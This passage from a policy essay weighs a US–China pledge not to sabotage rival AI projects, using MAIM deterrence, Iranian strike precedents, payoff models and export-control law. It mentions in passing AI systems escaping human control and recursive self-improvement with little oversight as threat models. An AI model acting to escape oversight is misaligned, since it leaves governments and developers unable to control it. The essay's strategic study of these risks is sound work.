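The most recent case involved far more force. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites for a week and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. The United States then attacked three sites with its largest conventional bombs and cruise missiles. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program, but an early US military intelligence report put the setback at only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, Associated Press). *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) gives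 the Pentagon's estimate as one to two years and that of Israel's atomic energy commission as "many years". Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

These people had different reasons to make the damage look large or small, and they were also measuring different things. Rebuilding a ruined plant may take years, but making a bomb from surviving uranium may take months. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats what happened to the uranium and the underground facilities as central to how long the setback would last.

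By 2026, US intelligence estimated that the strikes had set Iran back only fairly modestly. It thought Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the strikes, and about nine months to a year after them. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reported that this estimate had not changed after two months of a new war, which began in February 2026. That war had mostly targeted Iran's conventional forces, so it did not fully test what more bombing could do. In August, Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs.

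That uranium, about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, is roughly comparable to model weights. Large factories took years to produce it, but it is small enough to move or hide. Weights are even harder to eliminate because their owner can copy them. The attacks also made the program harder to monitor. The IAEA reported in November 2026 that it still did not know what had happened to the stockpile and that its inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A state that bombed a rival's data centers might likewise find it harder to learn what the rival built next.

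Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the countries that attacked them, and neither could easily replace what it had lost. The United States and China would probably recover faster. But a six-month delay might decide an AI race in which the leader is six months ahead, while it matters little to a country content to get the bomb eventually.

### If hackers can no longer get in

An attack also shows the victim where it is weak. Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports that the number of Iranian centrifuges rose after the worm was discovered in 2010. This does not prove that the worm helped, since Iran had planned to expand anyway. But a hacking method often works only until the victim understands it,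 and AI developers have the money to repair their systems quickly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this argument further, saying that governments and companies will protect AI projects better as the projects become more important. Developers may use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix bugs, and better surveillance may make it harder for insiders to do damage. If hacking and insider sabotage no longer work, a state that wants to stop its rival will have only missiles left. It might then attack a data center in the mistaken belief that its rival was training a dangerous model there, and the victim might respond with nuclear weapons.

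MAIM's supporters want states to avoid this by keeping data centers vulnerable. States may be able to keep the buildings vulnerable by agreeing not to build underground. Keeping the software vulnerable is much less plausible, because the strong digital security a developer needs against thieves and criminals also keeps out foreign saboteurs.

The two philosophers acknowledge that it is uncertain whether defenders will win, because AI can also help attackers find flaws. But they note that even in wars between states with skilled hackers, few cyberattacks have done very serious damage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a state may not know whether its milder methods will work until it tries them. If they fail, the state will have revealed its intentions without stopping the project, and must either give up or do something more violent.

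Hardening therefore changes what a state would give up by making the pledge. While data centers remain easy to hack, a state that promises not to hack them gives up an easy way to cause some delay. If they become secure, it gives up little by making that promise, and its main concession is the promise not to launch missiles.

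## Why might rivals be safer if both promised not to strike?

If a state promises not to sabotage its rival's AI projects, and the rival makes the same promise and keeps it, the state no longer has to fear an attack on its own projects. The state is also safer because its rival has less to fear, and a government that expects to be attacked soon may decide to attack first.

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this danger in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published in the same month as the MAIM paper. They doubted that either country could carry out the threat, since neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. They feared the result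 would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw.

These objections are in slight tension, because a threat that nobody can carry out should not frighten anyone. But a government might fear hackers, or missiles aimed at its ten largest data centers, even if it knew that its rival could not destroy everything. The argument about hundreds of targets applies more to an attacker who wants to stop a rival for good than to one who would settle for a few months' delay.

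### What kept the nuclear peace

In his later essay, from early 2026, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then rested on each superpower's secure ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. Mazarr concedes that both superpowers experimented with weapons and plans for a first strike, but he thinks their senior leaders always recognized that large-scale nuclear attacks were futile. They may not always have recognized this, but neither side ever considered a first strike safe enough to try.

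A non-sabotage pledge would fit the Cold War pattern better than MAIM does, because each state would renounce attacking first but keep its ability to retaliate.

Mazarr makes the pledge one of four parts of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Alongside the formal commitments, the United States would be open about its military posture and work with China on dangers both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. It would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. Second, it would gather as much intelligence as it could about Chinese AI, watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve its ability to trace attacks. Third, it would keep investing so that it never fell far enough behind to panic.

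The central element is resilience, which means the United States would hide, disperse, defend and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and build spare capacity. It would also prepare the rest of society, for example by protecting power and water systems and training people to keep services running when computers fail. Mazarr expects powerful AI to bring a long series of separate dangers, such as a homemade pathogen or an AI that causes harm on its own, and bombing another country's data centers would do little about most of them.

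Parts of Mazarr's strategy conflict. Hiding a data center makes it harder to attack but also harder to monitor, so if both countries took his advice, each would hide the facilities the other most wanted to monitor. He also recommends heavy American investment as a source of confidence, but China's leaders might see it as a bid for dominance.

RAND has since published a strategy that relies mainly on resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons that an adversary might develop quickly. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States could do much of this without China's agreement,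 so it would be easier to start than a mutual pledge.

Resilience costs money, however. Mueller had earlier discussed this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A state pays for most defenses in advance, he points out, whether or not anyone attacks, and an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. Threatening retaliation may be cheaper, since the United States already maintains forces to deter China. But he thinks the threat would probably have to go beyond damaging the attacker's own AI industry.

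The victim would also have to work out whom to punish. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players acting as US policymakers faced a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Over seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, they struggled to identify the attacker and agree on a response in time. An attacker who expects such confusion may not fear retaliation much.

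### A small game

A simple game shows how fear can lead to an attack that neither side wants, and where a pledge might help. Two states each choose whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show one state's results; the other state faces the same choice.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 0 | −60 |
| State strikes | −20 | −50 |

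A state that strikes a rival that would have waited loses 20, because of retaliation and lost trade. A state that waits and is struck loses 60. If both strike, each loses 50 rather than 60, because its own attack has weakened the rival.

Let p be the probability that the rival will strike. The state can then expect:

waiting: −60p

striking: −20(1 − p) − 50p = −20 − 30p

A state does at least as well by waiting as by striking if 60p ≤ 20 + 30p, which means p ≤ 2/3. If p is higher, the state does better by striking, even though it would much prefer that neither side did. The game therefore has two stable outcomes. Both states wait and lose nothing if they expect peace, but both strike and lose 50 each if they expect an attack.

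Resilience raises the limit. If backups and hardened buildings cut the loss from being struck to 55, waiting is better up to p = 0.8. If they cut it to 50, striking first is never better than waiting, however likely the state thinks an attack is. Secure retaliation also raises the limit, because it increases the loss a state suffers after striking first. If the loss from striking a waiting rival is 40 instead of 20, the limit is again 0.8, even without the extra resilience.

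A pledge lowers p, the chance of attack as the state sees it, without changing the payoffs. Suppose a state puts that chance at 0.7, just above the original limit. If a pledge persuades it that the chance is 0.6, it will wait. So a pledge that the state believes could prevent a war even if nobody builds physical defenses.

### Why a promise may not be enough

A state that plans to strike wants its rival to wait, because it will then lose 20 instead of 50, so it has good reason to promise not to strike. A state that intends to wait will make the same promise. If both kinds of state would certainly sign, the rival learns nothing from the signature, and p stays at 0.7.

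The promise becomes informative if would-be attackers are less willing to make it. Suppose half of them refuse, perhaps because breaking a public promise would cost them allies, while every peaceful state signs. After seeing a signature, the rival can revise its estimate:

p = (0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 0.54

This is well below 2/3. The wording of the pledge may therefore matter less than any accompanying measures that would leave an attacker worse off.

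Even a sincere promise can fail if circumstances change. A government might intend to leave its rival alone, then learn three years later that the rival is about to build superintelligence. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Two states would both benefit from a bargain, but they know that one of them will later have reason to break it. The problem is especially severe when one state is gaining power quickly. It may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

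In an AI race, the lagging state needs assurance that the leader will not use superintelligence to dominate it, and a non-sabotage pledge does not provide that. Suppose the lagging state expects to lose 30 through domination even if nobody strikes. Waiting then gives it −30 − 30p, while striking still gives it −20 − 30p. Striking is better by 10 whatever the value of p, so the lagging state would attack even if it fully believed the leader's promise not to strike.

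Mueller's chapter distinguishes preemptive attacks, which try to strike before the enemy does, from preventive attacks, which start a fight now because fighting later looks worse. If each rival believes the other's pledge not to strike, neither has a reason to preempt, but either may still have just as much reason to attack preventively. When Mazarr speaks of not preempting a rival's AI progress, he mostly means preventive attacks, which are harder to rule out with a promise.

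The leading state may also be tempted to strike. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether AGI might prompt states to use force, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to rivals. A state that already had AGI might attack to keep its monopoly, so a pledge would have to restrain it too.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by harming its rival, whatever the rival does. In this game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers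 that build up for everyone, such as misuse of AI or AI that escapes human control.

Root's result differs from the waiting game because the payoffs are different. A state that gains by attacking a peaceful rival will attack, so a promise is worth little, but reassurance can work if the state would lose by attacking. Game theory cannot be used to determine which payoffs the United States and China face, which depend largely on what happens to the country that finishes second.

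### What happens to the country that comes second?

Mazarr believes a state could survive coming second. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, probably over a longer period than some enthusiasts suggest, and at different times in different fields. Researchers would still have to test new discoveries, and factories would have to make new products. Fields such as biology and strategic decision-making may be too complicated for even a superintelligence to master quickly. If he is right, a rival will always be ahead in some things and behind in others, and no single moment will justify a war.

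Hendrycks and colleagues expect automated research to make the change much more abrupt. Mazarr's argument about delays is strongest for manufactured goods and weaker for hacking, because a state can use new software almost as soon as it exists.

Mazarr accepts that everything could change if a single profound threshold appeared and one country faced strategic defeat. In the game, the lagging state would then expect to lose 30 by waiting peacefully, and a pledge alone would no longer restrain it. If secure retaliation also raised the cost of striking first from 20 to 40, waiting would again be better as long as p was no more than one-half, and a believed pledge could help keep p that low. So if the premise of gradual arrival is false, the pledge depends much more on the rest of Mazarr's strategy.

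Slow progress could also be dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main risk is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She thinks faster and more open development might be safer. The thousand small steps Mazarr describes would give a nervous government no single moment at which to attack, but each step might also cause a false alarm.

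James Fearon, whose 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" made the commitment problem central to the study of war, argues instead in his chapter of the same collection that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power dominate another. Its owner would have to destroy all the other side's nuclear weapons in one blow or build a nearly perfect defense. Destroying the weapons would require finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The other side could add decoys, or choose its moves by tossing coins so that no machine could predict them. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

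Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, a much richer United States with AGI still could not conquer China, and China would have little reason to bomb American data centers to prevent it. If he is right, the loss from coming second in the game falls back towards zero, where a pledge has a chance of working.

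But Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own, which is one of the two dangers behind MAIM. The threat of nuclear retaliation, which may deter a government from invading, would not deter an AI that had escaped everyone's control. Fearon also accepts that AGI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, which would encourage both sides to build more weapons and make each more afraid of the other in a crisis.

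Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders might not believe him. Mueller emphasizes that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether they are right or wrong. So far, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems close to panic. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the United States build AGI first and then copy it, which would make an attack counterproductive.

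If so, p may already be well below the limit, and a pledge would change little in an ordinary year. It would matter more in a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, when each side had new reasons to expect an attack. But the crisis would also give each side new reasons to doubt the other's promises.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks players will take, and what makes the contest more or less stable. RAND describes the early results as initial observations and hypotheses, so they cannot supply a value for p. Players also know they face no real attack, so their choices are an uncertain guide to what a frightened government would do.

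## Would giving up sabotage remove a check on a reckless race?

If both countries keep the pledge, the one that leads in AI no longer has to worry that its rival will disable its most dangerous project, and that worry may be a useful check. As long as no treaty limits AI development, a government can race to superintelligence, and skip safety tests to save time, without breaking any promise. Its companies want to win, and its officials may see caution as helping the enemy. A rival government may be the only actor with both a strong reason to stop the race and some means of doing so.

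The threat of sabotage can work even if the two governments distrust each other and nobody carries it out. Barnett and Scher suggest that it might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative AI projects. If its rival pledged not to attack its projects, the leading country could relax that restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them as well. On this view, other countries would have reason to object if the two governments exchanged pledges, because they too rely on the threat of sabotage as a safeguard.

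### When the threat deters

A simple model shows what this objection requires. Suppose the leading state must choose between racing and careful development. In invented units, a successful race is worth G = 100 to it, and careful development is worth V = 40. If a rival sabotages the project, the state ends up with K = −20, whichever it chose. Let s be the probability that the rival sabotages a racing project, and f the probability that it sabotages a careful project by mistake. The state can then expect:

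racing: 100(1 − s) − 20s = 100 − 120s

careful development: 40(1 − f) − 20f = 40 − 60f

Careful development is the better choice when

40 − 60f > 100 − 120s

Moving the s term to the left and everything else to the right gives 120s > 60 + 60f. Dividing by 120 gives

s > 0.5 + 0.5f

A rival that never attacks careful projects by mistake deters racing if it would sabotage more than half of racing projects. Mistaken attacks raise this threshold because they make caution less rewarding. If the rival would also attack 40 percent of careful projects, it has to attack more than 70 percent of racing ones to deter racing.

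Now suppose the rival cannot tell the two kinds of project apart, so that f = s. The condition becomes s > 0.5 + 0.5s, or s > 1, which is impossible because s is a probability. Racing is better by 60(1 − s). This advantage shrinks as attacks become more likely and disappears only when they are certain, in which case the state gets −20 whatever it does.

A more aggressive rival can therefore deter less. A rival that waits for good evidence might sabotage 60 percent of racing projects and 10 percent of careful ones. That is enough to deter racing, because 60 percent is above the limit, which is then 55 percent. If the rival became nervous and acted on weaker evidence, it might sabotage 80 percent of racing projects but also 70 percent of careful ones. The limit would then rise to 85 percent, and the leader would do better by racing.

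If the rival keeps its pledge, s and f are both zero. Racing is then worth 100 and careful development 40, so the leader races. But the leader would also have raced without the pledge unless s was above the limit. The objection therefore succeeds only if the rival is likely to attack racers and good at recognizing them.

The 50 percent figure depends on the invented payoffs. For other payoffs, the condition is

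s > (G − V + f(V − K)) ÷ (G − K)

A leader who expected permanent dominance might value a successful race at 400 instead of 100. To deter it, a rival that made no mistakes would then have to sabotage more than 86 percent of racing projects. The required share also rises if the leader values caution less. If a successful race is worth 100 but the leader expects its rival to race, careful development might be worth only 10, which puts the required share at 75 percent.

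The most doubtful assumption is that sabotage puts a project out of the race. The earlier estimates of delay suggest that a large country would usually recover. Suppose a sabotaged racer repairs the damage and still wins half the time. Its average payoff is then 40, midway between 100 and −20, which is as good as careful development. Racing is then never the worse choice, even if sabotage is certain.

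The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney notes that many independent companies make the key decisions about AI in the United States, although he expects the government to take a more active role if China starts attacking their projects.

### Recognizing a dangerous project

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country could see enough to attack the right projects. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines American officials who learn that China is stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. An attack would then be the kind of mistake that raises f. Officials might also miss a better algorithm, which would lower s. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after using much less infrastructure than American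 developers needed for frontier models. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. But R1 was far from superintelligence, and a project large enough to build superintelligence might be harder to miss.

*Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state says it will respond. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, and the state must be able to explain the line clearly and monitor whether the rival crosses it. The state must also have the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The penalty must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about what it stands to gain or lose.

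Abecassis thinks MAIM fails mainly because of its red line. Its supporters propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs does AI research without human help and builds ever better successors. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a state could react. A recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify and stop it. A developer would not have to aim for one, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too.

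Abecassis also argues that the plan to win inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He suggests that the state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would amount to blackmail and be much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that threats can deter without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because a government that shuts down another country's power grid knows that it is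 attacking, whereas an AI developer might cross a vague line while doing what it had done the month before. Rivals may also have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, so it is hard to know whether the threat has protected it.

### Making the threat believable

Even a rival that could identify the right project might be afraid to attack it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that threats of retaliation can deter sabotage too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments will come to treat a large training run as an act of war, since most people now see it as normal business and would be appalled by missiles aimed at a data center.

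The article describes how the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its AI projects and making its progress difficult to judge from outside. It calls this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. If this is right, a leading state determined to race could weaken the threat of sabotage without needing a pledge from its rival. A defender of MAIM who commented on the article accepted that promising all-out retaliation was a plausible but destabilizing way to do this.

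Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation and so requires the victim to know who attacked. A saboteur only has to disable the project, and a developer may fear sabotage without knowing which country would be responsible. This is a good answer to the complaint that sabotage is hard to trace, but a weaker one to the point about retaliation. The saboteur still has to worry that the victim will find out who was responsible, and a missile strike would leave little doubt.

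Some critics say the penalty is too small. Abecassis argues that delay alone may not deter a state that believes its survival or world dominance is at stake. In two war games he mentions, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited, and a game's rules partly determine how well sabotage works in it.

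Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its program to avoid sabotage loses roughly what sabotage would have destroyed. In the model, V is then no higher than K, so no probability of sabotage deters the state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can direct their threats at especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that a state can avoid sabotage by choosing a safer method. This would keep V well above K. It is probably their best reply, but it again requires rivals to be able to tell the risky method from the safer one.

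Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that races regardless. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, others would have good evidence of its intentions. If it did negotiate, the parties could enforce an agreement because the means of detecting and stopping violations would already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the instability that critics fear to the race itself, since frightened states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had given it a name.

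If that is true, a pledge would not remove the temptation either. But the reply does not show that preparing for sabotage is safer than renouncing it.

### Delaney's three claims

Delaney gives rough probabilities for three claims in the argument for MAIM. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
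|---|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | Nuclear weapons may still protect China |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | It may think China is bluffing or move its projects underground |

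Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent, his probability that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. Multiplying only the first two gives 42 percent, a rough estimate of the chance that an American race would provoke effective sabotage. In the model, that chance had to reach 50 percent to deter the leader, even if the rival never made mistakes, so on these figures the leader would race.

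The comparison is loose because the limit comes from invented payoffs and a six-month delay differs from the failure assumed in the model. Delaney's estimates are also one analyst's judgment, and an American president might put the chance of sabotage much higher or much lower. Still, they are notable because Delaney takes the logic of MAIM seriously and thinks a threat can deter without clear red lines. He compares it to the threat facing Russian jets that stray near NATO airspace. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

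Delaney separates what will happen from what people should want. He compares three outcomes: a nuclear war caused by sabotage, a long joint slowdown brought about by the threat of sabotage, and an American race without Chinese interference. A non-sabotage pledge makes the third more likely, unless something else slows the United States. Whether that is worse than the other two depends largely on how hard it is to solve alignment, which means making an AI reliably do what its developers intend. If alignment is nearly impossible without years of extra work, Delaney thinks it may be right to force a slowdown even at some risk of war. If a nuclear war would be bad enough and sabotage made it likely enough, avoiding escalation should come first.

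Abecassis wants deterrence to begin earlier, with limits on advanced chip factories or on how much compute a country may gather in one place, because rivals could see violations more easily. He would therefore not use his criticism of MAIM to argue for a pledge. In the model, an early limit would raise s and lower f. It would also slow many useful kinds of AI and bring back the difficulty of pledges tied to limits.

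### How the threat could make a race worse

A state that fears sabotage can race in secret instead of giving up the race. Suppose rivals would sabotage 70 percent of open races and make no mistakes. An open race is then worth 100 − 84 = 16 to the leader, which prefers careful development at 40. But if hiding the project lowers the payoff by 10 and reduces the chance of sabotage to 40 percent, a secret race is worth 100 − 48 − 10 = 42. The leader then races in secret, even though the threat of sabotage seemed strong enough to make it develop carefully.

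Arnold expects states to hide their progress and spread false information that understates it. Rivals would then know less and make more mistakes, so deterrence would weaken over time. Israel's raid on Osirak is a partial precedent, since it led Iraq to start a secret weapons program.

A developer can also try to avoid sabotage by finishing sooner. If a racing project faces a 10 percent chance of sabotage each month, the total chance over a year is 1 − 0.9¹² = 72 percent, well above the model's lowest limit. If the developer finishes in six months, the chance is only 47 percent, and racing is worthwhile. The developer might save those months by cutting safety tests, and the threat of sabotage would then have made the project more dangerous. A saboteur might respond by attacking sooner, on less evidence.

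The threat could also affect the AI systems themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states that have to hold off a powerful adversary may build AIs that are good at gaining power over others, and that such AIs might be more likely to escape human control. They are unsure how much difference this would make, because states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway. They also see a benefit in deterrence, since any delay gives researchers more time to work on safety, but they do not know whether it is advisable on balance.

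No experiment has measured these effects, and the threat of sabotage is only one reason for secrecy and haste. Companies also hide their methods from competitors, and Mazarr favors hiding and dispersing American AI facilities even with a pledge of restraint. A country that has fallen behind will hurry because it fears domination, even if no one threatens its data centers. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that foreign governments might develop and use AI more and more recklessly to keep pace with the United States.

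Patell and Guest suggest addressing this fear with a credible American commitment never to use AI to threaten another nation's survival. They criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, without considering how the rival might earn some trust. They accept that making the commitment credible would be difficult. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today may seem trivial to a state that has since become overwhelmingly powerful, and a future president may have different aims. But an adversary would usually be unsure whether the United States could achieve dominance or would want to abuse it, so modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. A pledge not to sabotage rivals would remove one motive for secrecy and haste, and the American commitment might weaken another.

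### What else would restrain the leader?

The pledge, in its ordinary meaning, would still allow export controls, but they slow the country that can't buy the chips. American controls may hold China back without giving the United States any reason to be careful. They could even make racing more attractive to Washington by lengthening its lead.

Domestic regulation could restrain the leader if its government wanted to regulate, but a race weakens this check when it is most needed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and warns of a race to the bottom on safety rules. Companies also use the race to argue against regulation. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI has opposed some rules on copyrighted material by saying that they would hurt America's chances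 against China.

Companies can also pause on their own, as some did with part of their work in 2026. Such a pause doesn't require a foreign threat, but the company can end it at any time and may feel pressure to do so if competitors keep going.

The model above leaves out the fear of losing control of the AI, and including it can reverse the result. Suppose the leader thinks racing carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that it values at −500. Racing without sabotage is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, the same as careful development. If the leader thought the danger was any greater, it would choose caution even if its rival had promised never to sabotage it.

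But this calculation assumes that caution avoids the catastrophe. If the rival races anyway and creates the same 10 percent risk, careful development is worth only 0.9 × 40 − 50 = −14, and racing is again far better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point by comparing AGI with nuclear war. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike makes sense only if the prize is larger than

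(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where I is the cost of striking, π is the chance of disarming the enemy, and D is the damage if the strike fails and the enemy retaliates. The worse the war would be, the larger the prize has to be. In the paper's model of the AGI race, D has no effect on the decision, because waiting does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. Here the lost-check objection is at its strongest. Sabotage hurts the racer in particular, so it can still count against racing when a shared catastrophe does not.

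A rival will not necessarily race, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare two views of the situation. In the first, a state gets 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so it should race whatever its rival does. In the second, which accounts for the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation, the payoffs in the same order are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a state should race only if it expects its rival to race. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes. They also doubt that China is currently racing to AGI, and warn that the United States could cause the race it fears by starting one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. It models two states that can each race or pause, and calculates how harmful uncontrolled superintelligence has to be before pausing is in their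 interest.

All of this depends on whether political leaders take the danger seriously. The *Triple Risk* paper predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. They would then be slow to worry about losing control, but also unlikely to risk a war over a rival's data centers, so the threat of sabotage would be weak. If both governments became convinced of the danger, the threat would be more credible, but the leading state would also have its own reasons to slow down. A pledge is hardest to defend when the leading state is confident it can control superintelligence and its rival is terrified of what it will do with it. The leading state would then see little reason to be careful except the possibility of attack.

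## Where do espionage and export controls end and sabotage begin?

A government can slow a rival's AI project without breaking anything, for instance by refusing to sell it chips or by hiring its best engineers. A pledge that banned all such conduct would come close to banning the rivalry, and neither Washington nor Beijing would sign it. The pledge therefore needs a test that separates sabotage from other ways of slowing a rival.

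Under a workable test, an act is sabotage if it damages, alters or disables something the rival already has. Merely withholding something the rival wants does not count, nor does copying something and leaving the original working. "Alter" has to mean changing how the thing works, because almost any spying program changes a few files on the computer it enters.

Intent matters mainly for excusing accidents, such as spy software crashing a training run. Intent alone cannot distinguish export controls from sabotage, because the two often have the same aim. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the US chip rules of December 2024 as "aimed at delaying" China's development of advanced AI.

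Whether the victim can undo the effect also matters, because a developer that recovers in an hour has less reason for a drastic response than one whose data center has burned down. But a reversible act can still be sabotage. Hackers who encrypt a developer's files and later hand over the key have disabled those files in the meantime.

### Refusing to sell, rent or repair

Refusing to sell chips passes the test easily, since the rival loses nothing it had. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access is harder to classify. Earlier controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but they could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centers there sold computing power to China.

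The new rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a US license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier data center, so the rule also covers much smaller projects, although it exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

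The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data center that was already serving Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. A Chinese developer could therefore lose machines it was using to train a model.

By that test, this is still withholding. The developer never owned the chips, the US government is making a legal demand of whoever does, and the developer can take its saved weights elsewhere. If American hackers locked the developer out of the same machines, that would be sabotage, even though the developer would lose the same computing power. The rule is also public and leaves time to apply for a license or look for another supplier, whereas a hacked company may not know why its machines have stopped. A Chinese official might still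 think the distinction favors the United States.

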